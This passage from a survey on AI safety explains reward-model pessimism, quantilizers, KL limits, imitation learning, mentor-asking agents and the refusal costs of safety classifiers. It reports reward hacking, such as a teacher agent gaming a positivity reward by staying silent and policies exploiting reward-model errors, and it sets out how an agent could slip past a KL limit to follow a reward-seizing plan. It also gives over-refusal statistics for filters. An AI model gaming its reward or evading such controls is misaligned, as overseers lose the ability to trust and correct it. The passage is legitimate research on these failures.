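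The dispute therefore depends on whether people can build a judge that wins this contest and, if they can't, whether they would find out in time. Christiano wanted to turn as many safety problems as possible into learning problems and then see which ones proved hard, which he regarded as an empirical question. Yudkowsky worried that the answer might come too late. Even if a simple system learned a concept perfectly on test problems like its training problems, he would not take that as evidence about the untested, critical part. He did not object to trying both approaches in parallel.

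A judge and a boundary can fail in different places, which is a good reason to use both. The judge may approve a burrito that contains an unknown poison, but the boundary could still exclude it if it differs from every example. If the judge is as good as Christiano hoped, an explicit boundary adds little, but it could catch some of what a weaker judge misses.

### Lowering the score of unusual answers

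Researchers can use language models to test a boundary alongside a weak judge. A common way to improve a model's answers, called best-of-N, is to generate N answers to a question, score each with a reward model (a network trained on human judgements) and return the highest-scoring one. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) did this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model with 3 billion parameters, and an even smaller reward model, comparing up to 512 answers per question.

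Their method adds a second network, which tries to predict the numbers that the reward model computes internally as it processes an answer. This predictor trains only on typical answers, which the language model itself wrote to questions from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. It should predict well for answers like those and badly for unusual ones, so the size of its error, α, measures how unusual an answer is. The system returns the answer with the highest value of

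r − λ × α,

where r is the reward model's score and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies to each answer separately, unlike a KL limit on how far the AI's behaviour as a whole may drift. It is a form of pessimism, since it lowers an option's score in proportion to uncertainty about it.

The team also tried choosing the most typical answer without using the reward model. In the table, the first number is the percentage of questions answered correctly with the best N, and the second is the percentage with 512 answers. MATH-500 contains harder maths problems, and BIG-Bench Hard contains difficult reasoning tasks, many outside mathematics.

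| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |
| Typicality alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

With the reward model alone, a wider search eventually made the answers worse on all three sets, and far worse on BIG-Bench Hard. The penalty removed most of the loss on GSM8K and about half on BIG-Bench Hard, where typicality alone did far better than either of the other methods.

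Typicality alone works best there because a high enough reward can outweigh any fixed penalty. Yu and colleagues measure both r and α in standard deviations from the average. If λ is 0.8, an answer with a reward of 3 and an α of 2 scores 3 − 1.6 = 1.4, which beats an ordinary answer with a reward of 0 and an α of −1, which scores 0.8. Letting reward outweigh the penalty is worth the risk if high rewards usually indicate good answers, as they still did to some extent on GSM8K. But the problems in BIG-Bench Hard were much harder than those the reward model had trained on, and it systematically favoured wrong answers that looked well reasoned. As a result, giving any weight to r did harm. The predictor was also outside its training distribution, but its preference for familiar patterns at least didn't steer it towards those answers.

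Two examples show what the penalty does. For a question about laundry, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. For a question about a pet shop, the penalty moved a short, correct solution from 976th to first. The laundry solution also lacked the required format for the final answer. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that many answers to easy questions had the right number in the wrong format, and that choosing typical answers filters these out. Part of the improvement therefore comes from better formatting rather than better reasoning.

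The results depended on how unusualness was measured. When the predictor had to match a random network instead of the reward model, accuracy on GSM8K with 512 answers never exceeded 74.9 per cent. Larger predictors matched the reward model's features more closely but selected worse answers, because they also predicted the features of unfamiliar answers well. This fits the earlier evidence that a distance's usefulness depends on the features used to compute it.

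Yu and colleagues also prove that the penalty helps in a simplified setting, where the reward model is exactly right about familiar features of an answer and possibly very wrong about the others. If the two groups of features vary equally and independently, plain selection gets about 71 per cent of the best achievable value, however many candidates it compares. With the penalty, the share approaches 100 per cent. This result can't explain the falls in the table, because 71 per cent of a growing maximum still grows. More importantly, the proof assumes that the reward model makes no mistakes about familiar features, so the accepted region contains no loopholes in this setting.

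The experiment used a small model and questions with checkable answers, where a familiar kind of answer is often the right one. The search was also fairly mild, because all 512 candidates were ordinary samples from the language model and none was designed to fool the predictor. Training an AI to maximise r − λ × α would reward it for finding answers that exploit errors in both networks.

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) train a language model with a penalty that grows as its answers move away from those it gave before this training. They measure that distance in the features of a reward model that learns to keep only the information that helps predict people's preferences. In those features, answers that exploit the reward model stand out from the earlier ones. The team found this pattern in four language models and 15 datasets,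 and proved that within their framework the penalty is a form of pessimism. But they relied on GPT-4 to identify which answers exploited the reward model. An answer that also fooled GPT-4 would not have been counted, so the results provide little evidence about loopholes that a capable judge also misses.

### When every model makes the same mistake

Another way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models and see how much they disagree. Developers have combined the scores by taking the average, by taking the lowest, or by subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula,

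−β × ln(average of e^(−r/β)),

where the average is over the scores r from the different models. It gives the worst expected score if an imagined opponent can shift weight towards the low scores but pays a price for doing so. When β is very large, the price is prohibitive and the formula gives the plain average. As β approaches zero, it gives the lowest score. If the scores follow a bell curve, it equals the average minus the variance divided by 2β.

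Suppose eight of ten models score an answer 1 and two score it 0, for an average of 0.8. With β = 1, the full formula gives 0.70 and the bell-curve version gives 0.71. With β = 0.05, the full formula gives 0.08, but the bell-curve version gives −0.98, far below the lowest score any model gave. A rule that subtracts variance can therefore be much too pessimistic when a few models strongly disagree with the rest. The variance is also hard to estimate. With five models, the typical error is about 71 per cent of the true value.

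Taking the lowest score is close to requiring unanimity, because an answer does well only if every model rates it highly. Like unanimity, it gives protection only if at least one of the models is right. Hahami and colleagues stress that pessimism works only if the estimated uncertainty reflects what the models don't know, and that models in a group can share failures. If all ten have learned to prefer long answers, they may all give a long, wrong answer a score of 1. The variance is then zero, and the formula gives 1 for every value of β.

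## Staying near the training distribution

Reward models that share a mistake will all give the same bad answer a high score, so developers also limit how far an agent's behaviour may move from behaviour they already trust. This limit is easy to confuse with a conservative concept because both keep an AI close to familiar examples. A conservative concept restricts which outcomes count as good, while the limit on behaviour keeps the agent's choices statistically close to a base policy, such as the habits of the cooks a robot learned from. Conservative planning instead restricts the means, by preferring plans whose steps resemble steps already known to be acceptable.

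### Outcomes, means and behaviour

A robot might use nanomachines to assemble a completely ordinary burrito. The burrito fits a narrow concept, but the plan isn't conservative, and no cook has ever behaved that way. Another robot might open a tin of beans exactly as its teachers did, but a fault at the factory has contaminated the tin. This robot used familiar means and copied the base policy perfectly, but the same actions now produce a poisonous burrito. A narrow concept could exclude this burrito, provided the robot predicted the poison.

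Suppose a third robot always cooks the beans before the rice, which human cooks do one time in a thousand. Its burritos are ordinary and every step is familiar, but its behaviour is far from the base policy. A fourth robot cooks as people do 999 times in a thousand and uses nanomachines the remaining time. On average it stays very close to the base policy, so a limit on average departure may allow it, but a conservative planner would avoid the nanomachines. Satisfying one constraint therefore doesn't guarantee either of the others.

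Arbital illustrates conservative planning with a computer game. An AI watches human players run around, then must get a character to move a box to the end of a room. The character can fly, but a conservative plan has it walk. Restricting an AI to familiar kinds of plans could also help when other safeguards fail. Suppose developers penalise an AI for side effects, but their measure has a loophole, and the best-scoring plan turns all matter within reach into pink cars. That plan would require taking stars apart for materials, which is an unfamiliar step, so a conservative planner wouldn't do it automatically.

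The backstop also misses some bad plans. Taylor and colleagues discuss an AI that has to build a house while changing as little else as possible. Living in the house would affect the owner's career and the local economy, so the AI might score better by keeping the owner out, and it could do that with a step as familiar as locking the door. Familiar methods can also be harmful in themselves. In an example from Arbital, an AI that seeks smiles gives people existing drugs such as heroin instead of inventing new ones. The page describes a conservative plan both as one that resembles the usual ways of getting the result and as one that resembles plans people have approved. Heroin is a known cause of smiles, so only the second description excludes it.

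### Picking from the top one per cent

In 2015, Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, a simple and exact limit on an agent's behaviour. According to MIRI's summary, the designer supplies a trusted distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks from that part at random. If q is 1, the agent just imitates. As q approaches 0, it tends towards picking the highest-scoring action that a person might take.

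If D(a) is the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, and Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer, then

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

A quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely as the trusted distribution to choose any given action. Multiplying each action's probability by its harm and adding up over all the actions shows that the quantilizer's expected harm is also at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. Suppose a cook is equally likely to take any of a million actions, and the one with the highest score would cause a disaster. A maximiser would take that action every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses at random among the 10,000 highest-scoring actions, so its risk of disaster is one in 10,000. The developers don't need to know which action is dangerous, or why.

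Quantilizers need a very safe starting point. If ordinary cooks cause a serious accident once in every 5,000 actions, the same guarantee allows a 2 per cent risk. The agent also gets little benefit from searching. One critic argued that a quantilizer is roughly equivalent to a perfect optimiser that must specify its strategy in fewer than log₂(1/q) bits. For q = 0.01, this is less than seven bits, about enough to pick one option out of 100.

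The guarantee covers a single decision. Suppose the agent quantilizes three decisions separately, and a disaster requires one particular combination of them. The disaster can then become up to 100 × 100 × 100, or a million, times as likely, so a base risk of one in a million no longer offers any protection. In a more extreme thought experiment, a trading AI decides every minute whether to buy or sell one share, and the trusted distribution gives each choice a probability of one half. Another computer records the choices as ones and zeros, and after a million of them it runs the result as a program. The AI could write a dangerous program this way without making any single trade more than twice as likely as before. It could instead quantilize the whole series as one decision, but then its seven bits of choice would have to cover all million trades.

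Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when a quantilizer gives the best available guarantee. He divides performance into the part the agent's score measures and the part the designer left out. Quantilizing is best when the omitted part can do only a limited amount of good. Otherwise a quantilizer may discard something valuable. For example, if a robot's score measures only speed, and the cooks who keep the kitchen clean are slower, the robot will copy the fast cooks who don't clean. If the omitted part has no limit in either direction, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

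Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with human demonstrations. In one, a one-legged robot had to hop forwards, but its score measured how far it leaned forwards, and an agent trained to maximise the score leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers beat the maximiser on all three tasks. A quantilizer substantially outperformed imitation only on the hopping task, with q = 0.01. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

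### A budget for unusual behaviour

Language model developers commonly use a softer limit. They start with a model trained to predict text, which serves as the base policy, and then train it to earn high scores from a reward model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe the quantity that this training maximises as

expected reward − β × KL(agent ‖ base policy),

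where β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence between two distributions P and Q is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x)).

For each thing the agent might do, the logarithm measures how much more likely the agent is to do it than the base policy, and the sum averages this over the agent's own behaviour, in nats. The base policy cooks beans first one time in a thousand, so for the robot that always does, the sum is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Suppose the base policy uses nanomachines with a probability of one in a million. For the robot that uses them one time in a thousand, the sum is only 0.006 nats. The harmless habit is therefore penalised over a thousand times more than the dangerous one.

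A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, from its trusted distribution. But an agent with a KL limit of 4.6 nats can use all of it on one action. It could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million action to about 38 per cent, whereas the quantilizer could raise it only to 0.01 per cent. A KL limit does completely rule out any action to which the base policy gives a probability of exactly zero, since the divergence would be infinite.

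### When the base policy is an imitation

Nobody can write down exactly how a trusted person would behave, so in practice the base policy is a learned imitation. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines how this affects the limit.

KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule that if two towns are each within a mile of a third, they are within two miles of each other. Suppose a trusted person never presses a certain button but, because of uncertainty, the imitation gives pressing it a probability of one in a thousand. An agent that presses the button one time in a thousand has a KL divergence of zero from the imitation. The person's divergence from the imitation is also tiny, about 0.001 nats. But the agent's divergence from the person is infinite, because the agent sometimes takes an action that has zero probability for the person.

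The main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computer program as a possible description of the person. Each program's prior probability halves with every additional bit of length, and the imitator updates by Bayes' rule as it observes the person. Each program that describes the person well has a slightly longer variant that makes the same predictions until some event E occurs, then follows a plan that earns nearly the maximum reward. Data from before E cannot distinguish the two programs, so when E happens, the variants still have a share of the imitator's probability and the agent can follow their plan.

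The cost of doing so, in bits, is at most about

d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ),

where K is the length of the shortest program that computes or recognises something. These terms add up to the extra length of the twin:

- K(U) is the length of the rule that scores outcomes. If the rule is to add up the rewards, this is very short.
- K(E) is the length of a description of the event, so something simple, such as the first power cut, makes a cheap trigger.
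- K(v × ξ) comes from the search for a plan. Here v is the score the plan has to beat, just below the best possible, and ξ is the probability the imitator gave to everything that has happened so far. The twin needs their product to tell when it has found a good enough plan. Since v can vary a little, there may be a value that makes the product a simple number.
- d is a small constant for the remaining code, which consists of a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few conditions.

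If the total were 20 bits, the twins would have about a millionth of the imitator's probability, and the agent could switch to their plan with a divergence of about 14 nats from the imitator. This divergence is incurred only once, because following the plan produces more and more evidence for the twins, and the imitator comes to predict the same behaviour. The bound therefore doesn't depend on how long the plan lasts, or on whether the person would ever have acted that way.

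More training data helps very little. It increases the bound only by using up simple events, so that the next unprecedented event takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets. The twins resemble the variants that prevented a learner from ever answering when it required unanimity, but here they allow the agent to act.

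The theorem shows that a policy with nearly maximal reward exists within the budget. Training might not find it, and the policy is dangerous only if the highest rewards come from something like seizing control of the reward channel. Real language models are also not ideal Bayesian imitators. Still, switching to another common measure doesn't help. If developers limit total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that two policies give to any set of outcomes, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the flawed reward. This is true even if the base policy copies the person perfectly.

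### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with the language model Mixtral. An agent built on Mixtral wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and the unmodified model wrote the student's replies. The agent received a reward between 0 and 1 for each reply, based on how positive the reply was. The unmodified model was also the base policy, and the agent had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. A fixed budget is stricter than the usual KL penalty, which a high enough reward can outweigh.

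With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. Conversations had a fixed length, so silence made room for many more rewards, and the agent dropped the blank lines between turns to fit in more. Most of the budget went to the first few replies, because once the transcript showed a teacher who didn't speak, the base model also predicted silence. With 10 nats, the agent used the same strategy with moderate success.

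With a KL budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base policy does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers repeatedly respond to an anxious student with silence even that often. If they are right, the agent was further from human behaviour than its budget implied. When conversations were longer but the total budget was the same, the average KL per word was lower, yet silence was about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. Developers who monitor only the average KL per word could therefore miss the problem.

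Another language model, GPT-3.5, compared pairs of transcripts and chose the base model's teacher over the 10-nat agent in 84.7 per cent of comparisons and over the 20-nat agent in 88.7 per cent. The team discarded one of its four 10-nat runs because that agent had not learned to earn much reward. The experiment doesn't test the argument's claim that reward-maximising plans are generally simple, because silence would be simple whether or not it maximised reward. It shows that an agent can steer an imitative base policy into a simple pattern that people would rarely follow, with only a small, one-off divergence from that policy.

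### An imitator that takes the lowest probability

The proposed remedy is to use a different imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, had already designed. It keeps all the models of the person that remain plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Because the models disagree, these probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remainder to ask the person what to do. With three plausible models of a cook, the result might look like this:

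| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook rice first | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Cook beans first | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Use nanomachines | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |

The lowest values add up to 0.65, so the imitator asks for help 35 per cent of the time. If it had averaged the models instead, it would have given nanomachines a probability of 0.10, which an agent could then amplify.

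This is a graded form of unanimity, which Cohen and colleagues describe as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". It has a similar guarantee: if a correct model of the person is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. Any agent within a given KL budget of the imitator is then within the same budget of the person, so the missing triangle inequality no longer matters, and the agent can't do anything the person would never do.

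The correct model stays in the plausible set with high probability only if the plausibility threshold is low enough. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* recommends setting it a few orders of magnitude below the prior probability of the correct model, which developers have to estimate. A lower threshold is safer but keeps more models, so the imitator asks for help more often. The requests become rare over time, because the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum, but somebody has to be available to answer them.

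The main obstacle is that nobody can compute the imitator, since it would have to weigh every program that might describe the person. Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating it with a group of trained models. They hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every relevant possibility. They knew of no leading language model trained this way, so they could not test the remedy. The remedy also protects only against actions the person would never take, so the agent might still open the contaminated tin, as a careful cook would.

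Imitators that developers can actually train may have the opposite fault. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied simulated robots whose base policies predicted an expert's movement as a bell curve. In situations unlike the demonstrations, the curves should have been wide, to reflect ignorance. Instead they became extremely narrow, so the networks were most certain where they knew least. The penalty for choosing a different movement contains the term

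(difference between the movements)² / (2 × variance).

For a difference of 0.5, this is 0.125 when the curve's standard deviation is 1, but 1,250 when it is 0.01. The penalty therefore pulled the agent strongly towards the base policy's bad guesses.

Rudner and colleagues replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical method whose uncertainty grows with distance from the examples. The robots then learned faster and performed better, because the agent could depart from the base policy where that policy was uncertain. This freedom makes sense for a robot learning to open a door in simulation. But if a wrong action could be catastrophic, the limit is supposed to prevent such freedom in unfamiliar situations, and the agent should ask for help there instead.

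### Rare answers with enormous scores

Staying close to even a perfect base policy may not be enough if the reward is sometimes wildly wrong. Kwa and colleagues treat the reward as the sum of an answer's true usefulness and an error. They prove that if the reward under the base policy has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are not very rare, an agent can get an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the base policy stays close to zero.

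For example, suppose the base policy has a 1/t² chance of giving an answer that scores above t. It then gives an answer that scores above 10,000 once in 100 million times. An agent that gives such an answer once in a thousand times, and otherwise behaves like the base policy, gains at least 10 points of average reward with a KL divergence of about 0.01 nats. If the high scores are pure error, its answers are on average no more useful than the base policy's. With a higher t, the same gain requires even less divergence.

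Errors with light tails, such as those that follow a bell curve, are less troublesome. If they are also independent of usefulness, loosening the KL penalty makes the best policy more useful without limit. Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models, and most of the evidence suggested light tails. They also searched directly for text with extreme scores. If a policy produced the best text from this search 1 per cent of the time, its average reward would rise by only 0.026, while its KL divergence would rise by 13.35 nats. The search could not cover every possible text, but it found no sign that a policy could gain much reward with little KL divergence.

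This is reassuring about those reward models, but not about the general method. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably aren't independent of usefulness, since earlier experiments found that answers got worse when developers optimised small reward models too hard. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training against imperfect reward models has worked as well as it has. Developers can also cap the reward, which removes the tail, but this can create a new error. If a trading agent's rewards have upper and lower limits, it gets the same penalty for every loss beyond the lower limit, however large.

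### Familiar actions, unfamiliar states

A KL limit on actions can also miss small changes that accumulate. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained an agent to give insulin to simulated diabetes patients, with a reward that put too much weight on the cost of the insulin. Each dose was only slightly smaller than the base policy's, but over time patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range, into states unfamiliar to the base policy.

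Laidlaw and colleagues therefore limit the distribution of states and actions that the agent encounters over time. They also replace KL with the χ² divergence, the average of P/Q − 1 over the agent's behaviour. It has no logarithm, so it penalises rare events much more heavily than KL does. In the heavy-tailed example, the agent's KL divergence was 0.01 nats, but its χ² divergence would be about 100, and raising t would not reduce it.

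Their guarantee assumes that the reward the agent sees has a correlation of r with the true reward under the base policy. If G is the agent's improvement in the reward it sees, then its improvement in true reward is at least

(G − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r,

with both improvements measured in standard deviations. Suppose r is 0.8 and G is 2. If χ² is 4, the true improvement is at least 1 standard deviation. If χ² is 16, the formula gives −0.5, so the agent might be worse than the base policy.

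In the insulin task, the base policy had a true reward of −72.6 (in thousands), and an agent trained with no limit scored −599.0. The best limits on actions gave −73.4 with KL and −74.8 with χ², both slightly worse than the base policy. A χ² limit on states and actions gave −47.6, close to the −43.4 of an agent trained on the true reward. Limits on states, or on states and actions, also gave the best results in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and a small grid world. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, limiting states is the same as limiting actions, but they differ when a model holds long conversations or uses tools.

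These figures use the best penalty strength for each method, which the team could identify only because it knew the true reward. The guarantee also applies only if the agent never enters a state that the base policy never visits. It therefore provides no guidance on acting safely after an unprecedented event, the situation that worried Cohen and colleagues. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition of a correlated reward, so developers would again need to know how well the reward works under the base policy.

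### A cautious start with worse results

Developers often train a model on stored examples first, keeping it close to a reference model, and then train it further against a reward model. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) found that a more conservative first stage led to more damage in the second. The researchers trained a language model with 14 billion parameters on examples of human preferences at three levels of conservatism, then trained each version on maths problems against three smaller reward models. They measured damage by how far the reward outran the share of correct answers, added up over the second stage. The damage was 31.1 for the least conservative version, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most conservative.

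With only three settings, the results would fall in increasing order one time in six even if conservatism had no effect. The experiment also covered only one combination of models, and the second stage used a stronger penalty for the more conservative versions, so the starting point wasn't the only thing that changed. The measure of damage is questionable because it counts only the moments when reward was ahead. Reward was behind most of the time, and by enormous amounts in the least conservative version.

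To explain the result, Sahoo and colleagues suggest that conservative training makes a model's answers less varied, and that this moves them away from the examples the reward models were trained on, making the reward models unreliable. Their measurements don't fit this explanation well. The entropy of the answers, a measure of their variety, was nearly identical at all three levels of conservatism, at 0.81 to 0.82. The distance from the reward models' training examples fell from about 0.175 to 0.163 as conservatism rose. The proof in the paper's appendix also implies that more conservatism increases entropy, which contradicts the claim it is supposed to support.

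Only the last step of the explanation matches the data, since disagreement among the reward models rose from 1.80 to 2.09. The most conservative model's answers were the closest to the reward models' training examples, but those models also disagreed about them most. Distance was measured from the average of general preference examples, while the answers were solutions to maths problems, so being slightly closer to that average may be weak evidence of whether the reward models could judge them.

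## What refusal costs in usefulness and competition

An AI that keeps to clear cases or familiar behaviour still has to do something when it meets a case it won't classify. It can stop, take a default action its developers chose, look for a more ordinary plan, or ask a person.

The ordinary plan often reduces usefulness the least of these. A cooking robot that can't tell whether a strange mushroom is edible can use an onion instead. But some tasks have no substitute, such as when a forager asks the robot about that particular mushroom.

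Stopping is harmless for a robot chopping onions, but it can do harm when a car is in the fast lane or a surgical robot is halfway through an operation. A program moving a bank's records to a new system may leave both systems unusable if it halts in the middle. For these cases, developers have to prepare a default action, such as pulling onto the hard shoulder. The default also depends on a learned concept, because a car in a tunnel with no shoulder must judge whether some other spot is a "safe place to stop". A cautious AI would check before each step that it could still reach a clearly safe stopping point. The records program, for example, might refuse to begin until it had a tested way to undo the transfer. Some refusals would then happen at the start of a task, where they do less damage.

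Asking only works if someone knows the answer and can give it in time. If a system handles a million cases a day and asks about 1 per cent of them, it asks 10,000 questions. At two minutes each, answering them would take about 42 people a full eight-hour day, and people who answer that many questions may start approving things without reading them. So it matters whether a system can learn to ask less without becoming dangerous.

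### How often an agent has to ask

Plaut and his co-authors at Berkeley have the most exact results on this. In their 2024 model, an agent faces T situations in turn, and in each one it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Let μₜ be the agent's probability of avoiding catastrophe in round t, given that none has happened yet, and let mₜ be the probability if the mentor had acted instead. The agent's shortfall, which learning theorists call regret, is

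(m₁ × m₂ × … × m_T) − (μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T).

The aim is for both this total and the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question to approach zero as T grows. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers and never observes how risky its actions were.

Plaut and colleagues first proved that this is impossible in general, even if the mentor is perfectly safe and safety carries over between similar situations. They divide the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and the agent can't learn which is safe from answers about other sections. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. Each wrong guess adds at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of catastrophe. But the agent has to guess in at least nine out of ten sections, and the risks add up, leaving it about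 a 1 in 77,000 chance of getting through all the rounds without a catastrophe.

The positive result also assumes that the mentor follows a rule from a family that the agent knows and that is not too rich. One measure of richness is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations to which the family can assign every possible combination of answers. Rules of the form "treat any spot larger than a certain size" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule treats the smaller of two spots and leaves the larger. A finite VC dimension is enough only if the situations are also fairly spread out, so that no group of them is more than a fixed number of times as likely as under some reference distribution. If an adversary can choose the situations freely, the family must meet a stricter requirement, a finite Littlestone dimension. The spot-size rules fail it because the adversary can keep presenting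 spots closer and closer to the threshold.

The agent then combines two habits. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action by weighing the rules in the family, and random questions to the mentor correct the weights. Before acting, the agent measures the distance to the nearest situation in which the mentor took that same action when asked. If the distance is more than a limit ε, it asks. A familiar-looking situation can therefore still prompt a question, if the mentor did something else in all the situations like it. The first habit keeps mistakes rare and the second keeps each one cheap, so that the extra risk, added up over all the rounds, is at most

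L × ε × (number of mistakes),

where L limits how fast safety can change with distance. If L is 0.1, ε is 0.001 and the agent makes 100 mistakes, it adds at most 0.01 to the risk.

In the improved version from 2025, if each situation is a list of n numbers, the extra risk shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)) × log T, and the number of questions grows roughly in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Leaving out the constant factors, the second expression gives these figures:

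| Numbers describing each situation | Questions in a million rounds | Rounds before the share of questions falls to 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 10^8 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10^12 |
| 10 | 530,000 | 10^44 |
| 100 | 930,000 | 10^404 |

The rate of questions to the mentor falls towards zero, but too slowly to matter for anything as detailed as a photograph. Most of the questions are needed to cover the space of situations. Plaut and colleagues point out that a stock of recorded examples could spare the mentor many of these questions, and they state that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It also requires perfect measurement of the distances between situations.

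The 2025 paper shows that an agent of this kind can also perform well. In its example, an agent chooses between two doors, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Some earlier standards would count an agent in the low-reward room as a success, since no later action could improve its position. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. They prove that the average gap per round approaches zero, so in the long run caution does not lower the agent's average reward relative to the mentor's. Unlike the pessimistic imitator, which cannot be computed, this agent needs only a known family of rules and a measure of distance.

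Both guarantees are only as good as the mentor. An agent that learned from a doctor may miss any tumour she would miss. The 2024 paper suggests that it may be better to avoid applications where no one acts safely almost all the time.

### Asking too late

An agent with a good mentor can still ask for help at the wrong moment. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past monsters to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level, so the agent learned to head right. In the tests the coin could be anywhere, but the agent still headed right and ignored it. A second agent, trained with coins in varied places, acted as the mentor.

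The team first had the agent ask when its choice of action looked uncertain, for example when its most probable action had a much lower probability than was usual in training. All five such measures did better than never asking. But the agent asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it came to a coin in the middle of the level, which was the real difference from training.

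Next, the team tried a detector for unusual observations, using either the game's image or the agent's internal features. The detector did better than the measures of uncertainty, but so did asking the mentor at random moments, which performed about as well as the detector. Random questions probably helped because some came early enough for the mentor to steer the character to the coin.

To find out how much better an agent could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two more systems to decide when to ask, this time on the test levels themselves. Developers couldn't do that in practice because they don't have the unfamiliar situations in advance. The system given the image asked 11.4 per cent of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The system given only the agent's internal features asked 6.1 per cent of the time with a coin and 13.4 per cent without. It had learned to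 ask near ledges, where coins often lay, probably because the agent's features don't represent the coin at all. Running right had always been enough to earn the reward.

This is a practical case of what Yang and colleagues proved, that detectors can't find a difference that the features have discarded. The CoinRun result comes from one game and one training method, and a model trained on much broader data would probably notice a misplaced coin. Still, the guarantees above depend on the agent recognizing unfamiliar situations, and in CoinRun it did not. The agent lost only a coin by waiting, but asking for help only after a plan goes wrong offers little protection against irreversible mistakes.

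### How many good requests a filter rejects

For language models, the usual measure of lost usefulness is the share of harmless requests that a safeguard refuses. In an early study, *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) built a filter to stop a story-writing model from describing injuries. Even a very strict setting had little effect on the quality of the stories. Stories are a favourable case, because there are many ways to continue one without anybody getting hurt. The filter still missed some injuries. Further training doubled the time that people with a special search tool needed to find a failure, but only from 13 minutes to 26.

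Filters for real users have become less intrusive since then. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, described classifiers that block requests and answers about subjects such as chemical weapons. They raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and running costs by about 24 per cent. The system in the successor paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), refused 0.05 per cent of traffic. It screens everything with a classifier that needs little computation and passes suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. The first classifier can flag exchanges more broadly because a false alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

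Even a low refusal rate can mean many needless refusals for every dangerous request. If one request in 100,000 is dangerous, a filter that refuses 0.05 per cent of traffic refuses about 50 harmless requests for each dangerous one it could stop. The refusals also won't be spread evenly. If biologists send 1 per cent of all requests and receive all the refusals, the filter refuses 5 per cent of what they ask. A laboratory might find that intolerable even though most customers would never notice the filter.

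Developers can also send requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them. Anthropic's safeguards did this with some requests when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Suppose the stronger model would handle 90 of 100 such requests well and the weaker one 70. Rerouting them all would lose 20 good answers, while refusing them all would lose 90. Rerouting protects people only if the weaker model can't provide the dangerous help itself.

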